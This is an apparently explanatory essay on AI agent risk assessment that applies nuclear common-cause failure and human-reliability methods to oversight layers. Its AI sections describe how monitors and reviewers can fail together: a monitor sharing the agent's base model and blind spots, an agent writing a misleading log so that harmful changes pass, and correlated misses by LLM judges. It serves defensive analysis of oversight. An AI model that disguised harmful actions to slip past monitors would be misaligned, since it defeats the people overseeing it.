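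With this method, the result depends mostly on the estimates. If an assessor knows each of three conditional probabilities only to within a factor of ten, the possible values of their product could span a factor of 1,000. The method also reports the highest risk level among the scenarios rather than an average, which would dilute it. But if ten unrelated scenarios each have a probability of 1 in 1,000, the probability that at least one occurs is nearly 1 in 100. Readers need the full list of scenarios to see this, because the headline level reflects only the highest-rated scenario.

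### What analysts of human error do

The closest precedent is estimating human error in nuclear plants, where analysts have argued for much longer about whether to add or multiply factors. The SPAR-H method multiplies a base error probability by a value for each of eight features of the situation: available time, stress, experience and training, complexity, ergonomics, procedures, fitness for duty and work processes. It treats these features as independent.

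The SPAR-H formula that keeps results below 1 does not correct for double counting. For a base of 0.01 and a combined multiplier of 500, it gives 0.83 instead of 5. But for a base of 0.001 and a combined multiplier of 10, it gives 0.0099 instead of 0.01, so if the multiplier of 10 counts the same problem twice, the error remains. The formula multiplies the odds, so it includes no interactions on that scale.

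In a review for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, *Human Reliability Analysis Methods for Calculating Effects of Performance Influencing Factors*, Baweja, Coles and colleagues (2023) examined the main methods and interviewed eight people who had developed or studied them. The interviewees had no strong views on whether to add or multiply the factors, and generally said their method's formula was a historical convention. All but one thought the factors probably depend on one another, although most of the methods treat them as independent.

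Two of the methods account for dependence between factors, and they push the estimate in different directions. CREAM, from the late 1990s, has nine conditions, and one of them, working conditions, depends on five others, such as available time and training. If four of those five make performance worse, the analyst should adjust working conditions for the worse too, so the correlation adds another bad rating. In SLIM, from the 1980s, experts rate tasks on several scales and merge two scales if they turn out to be too highly correlated, so that the same problem isn't counted twice. An assessor who only knows that two factors are correlated can't tell which treatment is right. CREAM's adjustment makes sense if the analyst has overlooked something about the working conditions, and merging makes sense if both scales measure the same thing.

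SLIM also shows how easy it is to mix up scales. It adds the weighted ratings of a task to get an index $S$, so Baweja and colleagues describe it as additive, in contrast to the other methods. But it then converts the index into an error probability by

$$\log p = aS + b.$$

Adding ratings on a logarithmic scale is equivalent to multiplying their effects, so a one-point change in a rating multiplies the error probability by the same amount whatever the other ratings are, as in the log-linear model.

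A newer method from the NRC's staff really does add. Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra (2022), in *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)*, set it out, and the NRC has been exploring whether to use it in place of SPAR-H for assessing events at plants. The formula is

$$p = \left[1 - \prod_i (1 - b_i)\right] \left[1 + \sum_j (w_j - 1)\right] \frac{1}{R}.$$

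The $b_i$ are error probabilities for three basic factors, which are the available information, the complexity of the task and how familiar the situation is. They combine as independent causes, like the terms in OWASP's formula. The $w_j$ are weights for up to 17 other factors, and $R$ allows for recovery from the error. (The NRC has separate guidance for dependence between one human error and the next.)

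Two weights of 10 combine to $1 + 9 + 9 = 19$, where SPAR-H would have 100. Applied to the long task with broad access, this gives the 0.00019 from before. The gap widens quickly with the number of factors, and even five modest weights of 2 give 6 by addition and 32 by multiplication. The formula has no separate interaction term, but someone used to multiplying could describe it as having one for every pair of weights. For two weights the implied interaction factor is

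$$\frac{w_1 + w_2 - 1}{w_1 w_2},$$

which is 0.19 for two weights of 10 and 0.75 for two weights of 2.

Some evidence supports adding the effects of separate factors. Baweja and colleagues summarise experiments on how people perform under several influences at once, such as heat and noise. The results were mixed, but on the whole the effects added up, and a joint effect larger than the sum was very rare. Because many studies covered only one or two factors, Baweja and colleagues recommend experiments with three at a time. The NRC's database of human error now has a separate table for the combined effects of several factors.

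Baweja and colleagues also suggest that multiplying might be appropriate after all, because the interviewees thought the factors were interrelated. This doesn't follow, because two factors that nearly always occur together can still have effects that add.

There is also little reason to apply the additive result to AI agents. Heat and noise both act on the same person's performance, while an agent's running time affects how often something can go wrong and its access affects how much damage follows. The experiments also measured ordinary performance, not rare disasters. The more modest lesson for AI assessors is that experienced analysts built most of their methods on multiplication without testing it, and much of the evidence researchers later found went against it.

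### How much data would it take?

Four factors with two levels each form 16 combinations. A complete log-linear model also has 16 parameters: a base risk, four main effects, six pairwise interactions, four three-way interactions and one four-way interaction. Without the three-way and four-way interactions, the model still has eleven parameters. If each factor had five levels, there would be 625 combinations.

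Suppose an assessor wants to see ten harmful events in each of the 16 combinations, and such events occur once in 1,000 runs. The assessor would need 10,000 runs per combination, or 160,000 in total. If every run lasts two weeks, like the deployment task, the total running time is about 6,000 years, although a developer could do many of them at once.

The calculation also assumes that harm is equally common in every combination, which the assessor doesn't believe. In the example with only horizon and access, the risks were 0.00001 with neither factor, 0.0001 with either one, and 0.001 with both. Getting ten events from each of the four combinations takes about 1.2 million runs, a million of them on short tasks with narrow access, where harm is rarest. The assessor needs these runs because estimating an interaction requires comparing the other combinations with this one. If the assessor stops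 after 10,000 of these runs and sees no harm, they can only say with 95% confidence that the risk is below about 3 in 10,000, which is thirty times the true figure.

Even with ten events in each of the 16 combinations, a measured interaction factor of 5 would have a 95% range of about 2.7 to 9.3 from chance alone, assuming that the pairwise interaction is the same at every level of the other two factors. Estimating an interaction as precisely as the average effect of one factor takes four times as many runs.

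Records from real deployments are cheaper, but correlation between the factors makes them less informative. Of the two earlier companies, A spread its tasks evenly over the four combinations of autonomy and monitoring, while only 10 of B's 100 tasks had a good rating on one factor and a bad rating on the other. If harm were equally common in all four combinations, B would need about 2.8 times as many tasks as A to measure the interaction equally well. If the two ratings always went together, no number of tasks could separate their effects. An experiment avoids this problem by assigning the combinations deliberately, such as by running the same job in a sandbox with and without a monitor.

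### Estimating without catastrophes

Counting a more common proxy outcome, such as an agent breaking an access rule, can reduce the number of runs needed. If the proxy occurs in one run in ten, getting ten events in each of the 16 combinations takes only 1,600 runs.

The difficulty is getting from the proxy back to the harm. If serious harm always begins with a broken rule, then

$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{rule broken}) \times P(\text{harm} \mid \text{rule broken}),$$

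and the factors may change both terms. Suppose an agent with narrow access breaks a rule in 1% of runs, and one with broad access does so in 2%. With narrow access one broken rule in 10,000 leads to a catastrophe, and with broad access one in 1,000 does. The proxy suggests that broad access doubles the risk, but it actually multiplies it by 20. An interaction can go missing in the same way. If broad access makes a broken rule more dangerous only in long runs, the proxy may show no interaction between horizon and access at all.

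Proxy events that happen often also make interactions hard to measure, because their probabilities cannot rise far before reaching 100%. In the tests of tool choice described earlier, an untrained model made an over-privileged choice in 45% of cases. No factor can multiply that rate by ten, so fitting a log-linear model would produce negative interactions that only reflect this limit. Odds are a better scale for such data, but an interaction factor estimated on the odds scale at a base rate of 45% may still not apply to an event that happens once in 100,000 runs.

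Another option is to ask experts. Few people have a feel for interaction factors, so it's easier to describe four concrete tasks and ask for the risk of each. Someone who answers 0.00001, 0.0001, 0.0001 and 0.0005 has given an interaction factor of 0.5, since plain multiplication would make the last figure 0.001. Wisakanto and colleagues recommend that team members first estimate separately, then compare their reasons wherever they differ widely, and revise their estimates if they change their minds. The team then keeps the highest remaining estimate, to avoid understating the risk. This is reasonable for a single estimate, but if a team did it at each of three steps in a scenario and was three times too high each time, the product would be 27 times too high.

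SLIM needs at least two tasks with known error probabilities to set the constants $a$ and $b$ in its formula. Nobody has such reference points for AI catastrophes, so experts may agree on which tasks are riskier and still misjudge the risk of every task by orders of magnitude. Their errors are also likely to be correlated. Five experts who have read the same few incident reports don't provide five independent opinions, and their agreement may reflect those reports more than the actual risk.

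Bayesian networks, which Wisakanto and colleagues suggest for groups of related scenarios, can combine both kinds of evidence. A Bayesian network is a diagram with arrows from each variable to the variables that directly depend on it, and a table of conditional probabilities for each variable. In a network for the deployment agent, an arrow from "skill at disguise" to each safeguard would make the safeguards' miss rates rise and fall together. An arrow from task length to monitoring could represent engineers paying less attention during long tasks. Test results then update the probabilities throughout the network.

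A network does not remove the need for data. If harm depends directly on four two-level factors, its table still has 16 entries. An assessor can reduce these to five numbers by treating the factors as independent causes of harm, with one probability for each factor and one for everything else. This assumes that the factors combine as independent causes, without further interaction. When the risks are small, combining them this way is close to adding them. Every missing arrow is also an assumption of independence. The diagram makes these assumptions visible, so a colleague can ask for the evidence.

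Sometimes an assessor can calculate an interaction instead of estimating it. In the earlier calculation of the risk of hijacking, a longer task added risk only if the agent read outside pages, so the interaction between horizon and access follows from the structure of the calculation. The success rate of attacks is also high enough to measure in a few thousand attempts. An assessor can do this only for routes to harm that someone has thought of. For the others, the assessor can try a range of interaction factors. A range from 0.2 to 5 would put the risk of the long task with broad access between 0.0002 and 0.005.

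## How do nuclear risk analysts model failures with a shared cause?

The main weakness of the 0.00002 in the deployment example is that several safeguards could fail together for the same reason, which interaction factors don't describe. Nuclear engineers have worked on this problem for about fifty years because reactors rely on duplicate equipment. If one emergency pump fails to start, a second should take over. If each pump fails once in 100 demands, both should fail only once in 10,000, provided that no single cause can stop both.

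In probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), analysts estimate the probability of an accident by modelling the combinations of failures that lead to it. They have generally found that common-cause failures contribute a good deal to the loss of safety systems. Ma and Kvarfordt (2022), in *CCF Parameter Estimations, 2020 Update*, count an event as a common-cause failure if it meets four conditions. First, at least two components in the same system fail or deteriorate. Second, they do so close enough in time to make it uncertain whether the system could do its job. Third, a single cause is responsible, and something links the components so that others in the group are exposed to the same cause. Fourth, the cause is not the failure of separate equipment, such as a power supply.

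### Root causes and coupling factors

Rausand's *Common Cause Failures* divides a shared cause into two parts. The root cause explains why a component failed, and the coupling factor explains why the same thing happened to other components. If a technician calibrates two sensors using a table with a misprint, the misprint is the root cause, and the coupling factor is that the same technician used the same table for both sensors.

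An engineer can address either the root cause or the coupling factor. Correcting the table removes this root cause. Having different people calibrate the sensors from different documents leaves the misprint in place, but protects against that misprint and others that nobody has found yet. Rausand describes looking for coupling factors as looking for similarities, such as the same design, software, installation staff, maintenance procedures or location.

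Failures with a shared cause can happen at different times. Humid air in a production room may ruin one gas detector in March and another in May. If nobody tests the detectors until June, neither will detect a gas leak in late May. More frequent tests would shorten the time when both are broken, even if the room stayed humid.

### What goes into the fault tree?

A fault tree is a diagram that starts from an unwanted event and works down through the combinations of failures that could produce it. If analysts can name a shared cause and estimate its probability, they put it in the tree as an event of its own. Rausand gives the example of two pressure sensors that should detect high pressure. Both miss it if each fails at random, if someone has miscalibrated both, or if solids plug the connection through which both measure the pressure. With made-up probabilities of 0.01 for each random failure,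 0.001 for the miscalibration and 0.0005 for the plug, the probability that both sensors miss is about

$$0.01^2 + 0.001 + 0.0005 = 0.0016.$$

The two shared causes account for 94% of this, although each is much rarer than a random failure of one sensor.

No tree can include every shared cause. Analysts cover the rest with a parameter, which they usually estimate from past failures. This is called implicit modelling, whereas including a cause in the tree, as with the plug, is explicit modelling. If the tree already includes the plugged connection, analysts must exclude failures it caused when they estimate the parameter, or they will count the same cause twice.

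Some dependencies belong in the tree because they follow from how the plant works. *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model, Component-Specific Priors* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) discusses digital control systems, where two different problems are often called common-cause failure. If one controller operates several pumps, its failure can stop all of them, and the tree should show that connection. If redundant copies of the controller's software fail for the same reason, that is a common-cause failure in the usual sense, and a parameter may be the only practical way to represent it.

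### The beta factor

Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, trace the first guidance on failures with a shared cause to WASH-1400, the 1975 American reactor safety study. It sometimes estimated the probability of a joint failure as the square root of the product of a lower and an upper bound. At about the same time, the engineer Karl Fleming proposed the beta-factor model, which became the most common one. In this model, $\beta$ is the share of a component's failure probability that comes from causes that also disable the other components in its group.

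Let $q$ be the probability that a component fails for any reason. Split it into a shared part, $\beta q$, and an independent part, $(1-\beta)q$. Two identical components both fail if the shared cause occurs or if each fails independently, so

$$P(\text{both fail}) = \beta q + \big[(1-\beta)q\big]^2.$$

(Adding the two terms slightly overcounts the cases in which both things happen, but this is negligible when $q$ is small.) Naive multiplication gives $q^2$. Dividing by it shows how far off that is:

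$$\frac{P(\text{both fail})}{q^2} = \frac{\beta}{q} + (1-\beta)^2.$$

The table uses a beta of 0.1.

| One component fails | Both fail, if independent | Both fail, with $\beta = 0.1$ | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.0181 | 1.8 |
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.00108 | 10.8 |
| 0.001 | 0.000001 | 0.000101 | 101 |

Shared causes therefore matter most when the components are good. When components are poor, independent failures coincide fairly often, and the shared cause less than doubles the chance that both fail. As components improve, these coincidences almost disappear, and the shared cause accounts for nearly all the remaining joint failures. If failures were independent, making each component a tenth as likely to fail would make joint failure a hundredth as likely, but in the last step of the table the pair improves only about elevenfold.

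Even that assumes the improvement removes shared and independent failures in equal proportion. Suppose two components each have $q = 0.01$, of which 0.009 is independent and 0.001 is shared. If better manufacturing cuts the independent part to 0.0009 and leaves the shared part unchanged, $q$ falls to 0.0019, but both components still fail together with a probability of about 0.001. Beta rises from 0.1 to 0.53. An analyst who kept using 0.1 would put the joint probability at about 0.0002, five times too low.

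Rausand points out the opposite mistake. Suppose engineers remove half of the shared causes, and the analyst halves beta to 0.05 but leaves $q$ at 0.01. The formula then raises the independent part from 0.009 to 0.0095, although independent failures have not become more likely. This changes the joint probability by less than 2% here. A variant, the C-factor model, avoids this mistake by defining shared failures as a fraction of independent ones.

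### Three or more components

With three components, the beta-factor model assumes that a cause can disable one of them or all three, but never exactly two. A third component then adds almost no protection. With $q = 0.01$ and a beta of 0.1, the probability that every component fails is 0.00108 for two components and 0.00100 for three, and adding more components leaves it at 0.00100. The model is too pessimistic if some shared causes would leave the third component working. It can also be too optimistic for the many systems that need two working components out of three, because it leaves out causes that disable just two.

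The Multiple Greek Letter model adds a parameter for each further component. Beta becomes the probability that a failure's cause disables at least one companion. Gamma, $\gamma$, is the probability that it disables at least two, given that it disables at least one. (A fourth component needs a delta.) For three components, the failure probability of each one splits into

$$q = (1-\beta)q + \beta(1-\gamma)q + \beta\gamma q,$$

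where the terms stand for failing alone, failing with exactly one companion, and failing with both. A gamma of 1 gives the beta-factor model again. With a gamma of 0.5, half of the shared causes that reach a given component disable all three, and the results change as follows.

| Three components, $q = 0.01$ | Independent | $\beta = 0.1$ | $\beta = 0.1$, $\gamma = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least two fail | 0.0003 | 0.0012 | 0.0015 |
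| All three fail | 0.000001 | 0.0010 | 0.0005 |

The beta-factor model overstates the probability of losing all three by a factor of two and understates the probability of losing at least two by about a sixth. Both errors are small next to the error from assuming independence, which puts the probability of losing all three about 500 times too low. Someone with no data on gamma may reasonably prefer the simpler beta-factor model.

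### Counting events

Beta and gamma describe what happens to a component, but plants record events. The alpha-factor model works directly from the records. If $n_k$ is the number of failure events in which exactly $k$ components of a group failed, then

$$\alpha_k = \frac{n_k}{n_1 + n_2 + \dots + n_m}$$

is the share of events that involve $k$ of the $m$ components. Mosleh and Siu proposed the model in 1987, and O'Connor and Mosleh, in *Extending the Alpha Factor Model for Cause Based Treatment*, describe it as one of the most widely adopted.

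The NRC's guides made modelling failures with a shared cause standard practice in the United States. *Procedures for Treating Common Cause Failures in Safety and Reliability Studies* (Mosleh, Fleming and colleagues, 1989) provided the analytical background for a procedure in which analysts start with the system's fault tree, identify groups of components that could fail together, and only then estimate parameters. In 1998 the NRC published a database of failures, a first set of estimates from it and new modelling guidelines. Idaho National Laboratory maintains the database and has updated the estimates regularly since 2003.

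For failures to start in a group of two motor-driven pumps, Ma and colleagues give an $\alpha_2$ of 0.0107, which means about 1% of failure events involve both pumps. How $\alpha_2$ converts to a beta depends on how the plant tests its pumps.

Suppose first that the plant always tests both pumps on the same occasion. Of 10,000 failure events, 9,893 involve one pump and 107 involve two. That makes 10,107 pump failures, of which 214 are shared, so

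$$\beta = \frac{2\alpha_2}{\alpha_1 + 2\alpha_2} = \frac{214}{10107} \approx 0.0212.$$

Now suppose that the plant staggers its tests, with each pump on a different date, and checks the second pump immediately whenever the first one fails. Each pump still has the same number of scheduled tests, but there are now twice as many occasions on which a double failure could come to light. The same 107 double failures therefore imply half the probability of a double failure per occasion. The estimate for single failures doesn't change, because it depends on the number of tests of each pump. Beta is then simply

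$$\beta = \frac{n_2}{n_1+n_2} = \alpha_2 = 0.0107.$$

*Feasibility Study of Developing Alternative Common-Cause Failure Model for Event Assessment* (Ma, Knudsen and colleagues, 2021) gives the general formulas for both testing schemes. If each pump fails to start once in 1,000 demands, an illustrative figure, the probability that both fail is about 0.000022 under simultaneous testing and 0.000012 under staggered testing. If the failures were independent, it would be 0.000001. Ignoring shared causes therefore makes the estimate too low by a factor of more than ten, a much larger error than the factor of nearly two that comes from confusing the schemes.

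### How firm is a figure like 0.0107?

The pump figure is less precise than it looks because the records behind it, from American plants between 2006 and 2020, contain only four common-cause events, along with about 340 independent failures of this kind. Ma and Kvarfordt give their own average as 0.0108, with a 90% range from 0.0017 to 0.026.

The laboratory uses Bayesian estimation because there are only four events. It starts from a prior distribution, which describes what is plausible for any component, and updates it with the records for pumps. The prior average for a group of two is 0.0205, and the pump records lower it by about half.

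The four events together counted as only about 1.35 double failures, based on a comparison of the prior with the updated distribution. Analysts give an event less weight if the components were only partly degraded, if the failures were far apart in time, or if they doubt that the cause was shared. They also adjust events from larger or smaller groups to fit a group of two. Because the total is so small, reclassifying a single event could change the result noticeably.

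Adjusting for group size is especially doubtful when the data come from a smaller group than the one under study. If both pumps in a group of two failed, the analyst can't tell from the records whether a third would have failed as well, and so has to assume a probability. The recommended maximum was 0.85 until the 2003 update, when it was lowered to 0.5 because 0.85 was considered very conservative. Ma, Atwood and Schroeder (2021), in *Developing Generic Prior Distributions for Common Cause Failure Alpha Factors*, mention doubts about the technique and acknowledge that classifying events still takes engineering judgement. Two analysts check each event and outside experts review the results, which should catch mistakes but can't determine whether a third pump would have failed.

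### Does the cause make a difference?

If a pump fails because its room flooded, a second pump is much more likely to have failed too than if the first pump had a worn part. The ordinary alpha factor averages over these causes. This became a problem when the NRC used it to judge how serious a deficiency at a particular plant had been. The industry objected that if a failure had an environmental cause, for example, the calculation should leave out shared failures caused by design or human error.

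The causal alpha-factor model does this by sorting failures into five groups: component, design, environment, human and other. For cause $i$,

$$\alpha_{k,i} = \frac{n_{k,i}}{n_{1,i} + n_{2,i} + \dots + n_{m,i}}.$$

The average of these values, weighted by each cause's share of all failure events, is the ordinary alpha factor. For the pumps that fail to start, Ma and colleagues report an $\alpha_2$ of 0.0152 for design, 0.0194 for human causes and 0.0347 for the environment. The overall value is lower, at 0.0107, because the other two groups of causes bring the average down.

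The priors, which pool all component types, show a broadly similar pattern. Compared with the generic priors, environmental priors are two to three times as large, design priors are 40–80% higher, and priors for failures inside the component are about half as large. An environmental cause is usually outside the components, so it makes sense that it often affects more than one.

Wishart, Kiper and Beckton (2026), in *Review of the Causal Alpha Factor Method*, object that most failures don't have a single cause. They repeat an NRC example in which a pump fails from high humidity after maintenance staff didn't seal its control cabinet properly and a steam leak filled the room with moisture. The database accepts only one cause, so an analyst has to choose between environment and human error, and the choice affects two alpha factors. The records are also inconsistent. In one case, the entry for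 a common-cause event lists the cause as a manufacturing error, but the entry for one of the failed components lists it as wear.

Dividing a small number of events among five causes also leaves few in each group. Wishart and colleagues find that about a quarter of the estimates have an error factor above 20, and 5% have one above 10,000. The error factor is usually the ratio of the 95th percentile to the median, so an estimate with a factor of 10,000 hardly narrows the range of plausible values. They recommend asking experts instead wherever the factor exceeds 20. The three work for an industry research institute and a reactor manufacturer, and the industry has an interest in how the NRC grades deficiencies. However, anyone can check their complaints against the published estimates.

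Wishart and colleagues' most useful criticism concerns failures caused by extreme conditions, such as storm debris blocking a plant's water intake. For these failures $\alpha_2$ is 0.219, about ten times the generic prior. They argue that the model should include the storm as an explicit event that blocks the filters, instead of using a parameter, because the same storm may also force the reactor to shut down and make the cooling water necessary. A parameter treats the blockage as equally likely after any kind of shutdown.

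In the 2021 feasibility study, Ma and colleagues also considered a model that represents the cause itself. The model uses three probabilities for each cause: $c$, that the harmful condition exists at a component; $\eta$, that the condition extends to the other component; and $f$, that a component exposed to it fails. One component fails from this cause with probability $cf$, and both fail from a shared condition with probability $\eta c f^2$. With made-up values of 0.01 for $c$, 0.8 for $\eta$ and 0.5 for $f$, these probabilities are 0.005 and 0.002, so the second component fails in about 40% of the cases in which the first one does.

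In this model, an engineer can lower $\eta$ by separating the components and lower $f$ by making them sturdier. The model can also handle components that differ from one another, whereas the beta and alpha models assume that all members of a group have the same failure probability. But plants don't record harmful conditions that caused no failure, so $c$ and $f$ are hard to estimate separately. The study judged the model too complex for practical use and preferred the causal alpha factors. Ma and colleagues (2026) instead recommend ordinary alpha factors with a separate prior for each type of component, and report that no further research on the causal version is currently planned.

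### The data are running out

Common-cause failures in American plants have become much rarer.

| Period | All common-cause events | Events in which every component failed completely |
|---|---|---|
| 1997–2001 | 164 | 25 |
| 2002–2006 | 106 | 23 |
| 2007–2011 | 78 | 14 |
| 2012–2016 | 44 | 5 |
| 2017–2020 | 13 | 2 |

The last period is a year shorter than the others, but the number of events per year still fell from about 33 to about 3. This doesn't by itself mean that alpha or beta fell, since independent failures may also have become rarer. But the generic prior for a group of two did halve, from 0.041 (using 1991 to 2005 data) to 0.0205 (using 1997 to 2015 data).

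This is good for the plants, but it makes the estimates depend more and more on the priors. The turbine-driven pumps that supply backup water to steam generators are an extreme case. In an early version of the 2020 update, their $\alpha_2$ for failing to start was 0.0057. The calculation had wrongly included plants with only one such pump, where no pair can fail. After Ma and Kvarfordt removed those plants, five reactors remained, with no failures of this kind. The estimate rose to 0.0205, which is exactly the generic prior, so the records for these pumps contributed nothing to it.

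A generic prior can be very inaccurate for a particular component. Ma and colleagues report that priors based only on pumps are 40–70% lower than generic priors, while priors for strainers, which filter debris out of the water, are two to three times higher. They expect estimation to become even harder and think it may require new methods.

Analysts can also apply good data to the wrong group of components. The database counts failures within one reactor unit, but some risk models use parameters from those counts for diesel generators at neighbouring units, which probably have less in common than generators within one unit. NRC staff have discussed revising the guidance on such cases because uncertainty in the modelling can lead to overestimates of shared failures, so estimates can be too high as well as too low.

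### Setting beta without failure data

Many industries never had a failure database like this. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, provides a checklist instead. It has about 40 yes-or-no questions on eight subjects, including physical separation, diversity of technology and staff, maturity of the design, training, and control of temperature and humidity. Each "yes" earns points, and the assessor looks up the total in a table to find beta. A higher total gives a lower beta. According to Rausand, beta is between 0.5% and 5% for the logic unit that processes the signals, and between 1% and 10% for sensors and for the devices, such as valves, that carry out the logic unit's commands.

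The table only allows values of beta from 1% to 10%. Even a perfect score leaves beta at 1%, so nobody can use the table to claim full independence. For two sensors that each fail once in 1,000 demands, a beta of 1% makes a joint failure about eleven times more likely than if they failed independently. The 10% maximum also means the table can't represent a pair that usually fails together.

The British nuclear industry uses a similar procedure, the unified partial method. It scores eight underlying factors, such as separation, safety culture and operator interaction, and adds them with weights:

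$$\beta \approx w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_8x_8.$$

Rausand notes that the eight factors are not independent, that nobody has shown the relationship to be linear, and that common-cause failures are too rare to test it properly. So a method for estimating dependence has its own problem with correlated factors. It is still useful because each score points to something an engineer could inspect and improve.

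Software needs a different approach because two identical copies of a program that receive identical inputs will normally make the same mistake. Beta for software faults can therefore be close to 1, far above any value in the checklist's table. Each copy may also have different things in common with different components, so a modified beta-factor model for software lets one component belong to several groups, with a separate beta for each.

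Suppose four copies of a control program run on four computers, and two of the computers also read the same sensors. Of each copy's failures, 30% come from faults in the code that disable all four. For the two with common sensors, another 20% come from bad sensor data that disables only them. Ignoring coincidental failures, those two fail together with probability $0.5q$ and any other pair with probability $0.3q$, so a single beta can't describe both cases. Operating records contain too few software failures to estimate the betas, so analysts have to assess what the copies share, and the results depend heavily on their judgement.

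### Errors by people

A common database of failures is even less likely to exist for cases where a second operator checks the work of the first, or one operator does two steps in a row. For these cases, THERP, a method that Swain and Guttmann published for the NRC in 1983, defines five levels of dependence between the two errors. The analyst estimates the probability $p$ of the second error if the first had not happened, chooses a level, and uses both to calculate the probability of the second error given the first.

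| Dependence | Formula | $p = 0.01$ | $p = 0.001$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | $p$ | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| Low | $(1+19p)/20$ | 0.0595 | 0.051 |
| Moderate | $(1+6p)/7$ | 0.151 | 0.144 |
| High | $(1+p)/2$ | 0.505 | 0.501 |
| Complete | $1$ | 1 | 1 |

All five formulas have the form $d + (1-d)p$, with $d$ equal to 0, 1/20, 1/7, 1/2 or 1. With probability $d$, the first error leads to the second. Otherwise the second person errs at the usual rate, $p$. The beta factor rests on a similar idea, and in both models dependence limits the benefit of more reliable components. If dependence is low, a checker who becomes ten times more careful, with $p$ falling from 0.01 to 0.001, reduces the conditional probability only from 0.0595 to 0.051. Making the original checker independent would reduce it to 0.01.

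SPAR-H, the NRC method described earlier, uses the same five levels. Its analysts choose one by considering whether the same crew performs both actions, whether the actions are close together in time and place, and whether anything new prompts the second. It also limits the credit for long chains of checks. Dependence must be at least moderate for the third error in a sequence and at least high for the fourth. With $p = 0.01$ throughout and low dependence for the second error, the smallest probability that four people in a row all err is then

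$$0.01 \times 0.0595 \times 0.151 \times 0.505 \approx 0.000045,$$

compared with 0.00000001 under independence.

The weights 1/20, 1/7 and 1/2 are based on judgement rather than measurement. The gaps between levels are also large, particularly at the bottom of the scale. Moving from zero to low dependence raises the conditional probability sixfold when $p$ is 0.01 and about fiftyfold when $p$ is 0.001, so two analysts who disagree only about whether a second check is independent can reach very different results. None of the levels allows for an error that makes the next one less likely, as when an operator's slip sets off an alarm that makes everyone else in the control room more alert.

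## What would a common-cause model of one AI task look like?

The nuclear methods need little change to fit the deployment agent. The assessor lists the causes that could defeat more than one safeguard layer, models each cause they can estimate as a separate event, and uses a beta factor to cover the rest. Choosing beta is the difficult part, because the values for pumps and sensors are probably far too low for AI monitors.

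### Which causes reach which layers?

For the deployment agent's monitor, engineer and access limits, at least four shared causes are worth checking.

| Shared cause | Monitor | Engineer | Access limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task length | Needs a higher alarm threshold | Loses attention | Temporary permissions pile up |
| Common base model | May share the agent's blind spots | Affected only if an AI summarises the changes | Not affected |
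| Common context | Reads the agent's log | Reads the same log | Not affected |
| One configuration error | May stop sending alerts | May never receive the changes | May open the wrong servers |

The assessor knows the task length beforehand, so they don't have to assign it a probability and can use miss rates from runs of about two weeks.

A common base model mostly links the monitor to the agent. If both run on the same model and the agent wrongly treats an action as harmless, the monitor may do the same. The monitor would then miss a larger share of this agent's harmful actions than of harmful actions written by testers. Ghanem proposed measuring the ratio of these two shares. Product names don't always reveal such a link. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared a Google model with one from the company Writer. On questions that both models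 got wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 99.87% of the time, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between them.

### One beta for all three layers

The quickest version of the model names no causes and applies a single beta to everything. With a miss rate $q$ of 0.1 for each layer and a beta of 0.1, the probability that all three miss is

$$\beta q + \big[(1-\beta)q\big]^3 = 0.01 + 0.09^3 \approx 0.0107.$$

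Multiplying by the 0.02 probability of a harmful attempt gives about 0.00021, or one in 4,700. This is about 11 times the naive estimate of 0.00002, and nearly all of it comes from the shared term.

The assessor could use the THERP levels instead, although their authors meant them for human errors and only one of these layers is a person. Suppose the engineer's dependence on the monitor is moderate, because both read the same log, and the assessor cautiously rates the third layer's dependence as high. Then

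$$0.02 \times 0.1 \times \frac{1 + 6 \times 0.1}{7} \times \frac{1 + 0.1}{2} \approx 0.00025.$$

The two results are close because of the dependence levels chosen, so their agreement doesn't confirm either of them. With low dependence for both later layers, THERP gives 0.00004, only about twice the naive figure.

### Naming the causes

A more informative version models the known causes separately instead of including them in beta. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the monitor, the review system and the access system all read one settings file, which lists the live servers, the changes that need an engineer's review, and the credentials to issue. In one task in 200, an error in the file disables all three layers. Suppose also that in 2% of attempts the agent describes a harmful change so innocently in its log that both the monitor and the engineer let it through. The access limits don't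 depend on the log, so they still fail one time in ten.

Testers measured the 0.1 miss rates on correctly configured layers, so the assessor counts the configuration error in addition to them. The tests probably included misleading logs, so the assessor has to subtract the 0.02 for those from the monitor's and the engineer's rates, leaving 0.08 for each. The remaining misses get a smaller beta of 0.05, because the calculation now includes two of the shared causes explicitly.

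| How all three layers miss | Probability per attempt |
|---|---|
| Configuration error | 0.005 |
| Misleading log, and the access limits fail too | 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.002 |
| Unknown shared cause | 0.05 × 0.08 = 0.004 |
| Three separate misses | 0.0006 |
| Total | 0.0116 |

With a 0.02 chance of an attempt, the risk of the task is 0.00023. This is close to the result from a single beta only because the made-up numbers are of similar size. The longer calculation is useful because it shows what to fix. Checking the settings file before the task would remove 39% of the risk if the check caught nine errors in ten, while halving the separate misses of both the monitor and the engineer would remove about 4%.

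### How often do AI safeguards fail together?

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026), a preprint, provides the most direct measurement so far. It tests five safeguards on 1,119 actions that an agent might propose, such as running a command or changing a cloud setting. The preprint labels 560 of these as actions a safeguard should block. One safeguard is a rule layer, which compares the text of an action with 174 fixed patterns. The other four are language models acting as judges: GPT-5.5 and three Claude models (Haiku, Sonnet and Opus).

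| Pair | Missed by each alone | Missed by both, if independent | Missed by both, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule layer and Opus | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% (7 actions) |
| Haiku and Opus | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% (29 actions) |

Opus missed 59 of the 560 actions. The rule layer missed 7 of those 59, or 12%, which is about its usual rate. Haiku missed 29 of them, or 49%, nearly five times its usual rate. Multiplying the individual miss rates therefore gives a good estimate of how often Opus and the rule layer both miss an action, but a bad one for Opus and Haiku.

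The beta for the two judges is the value that makes the beta-factor formula match the measured joint rate:

$$0.1054\,\beta + \big[0.1054\,(1-\beta)\big]^2 = 0.0518,$$

which gives a beta of about 0.46, compared with 0.01 or 0.02 for the pair of motor-driven pumps and at most 0.1 in the IEC 61508 checklist. On the THERP scale, the 49% is a little below high dependence, which would give 55%.

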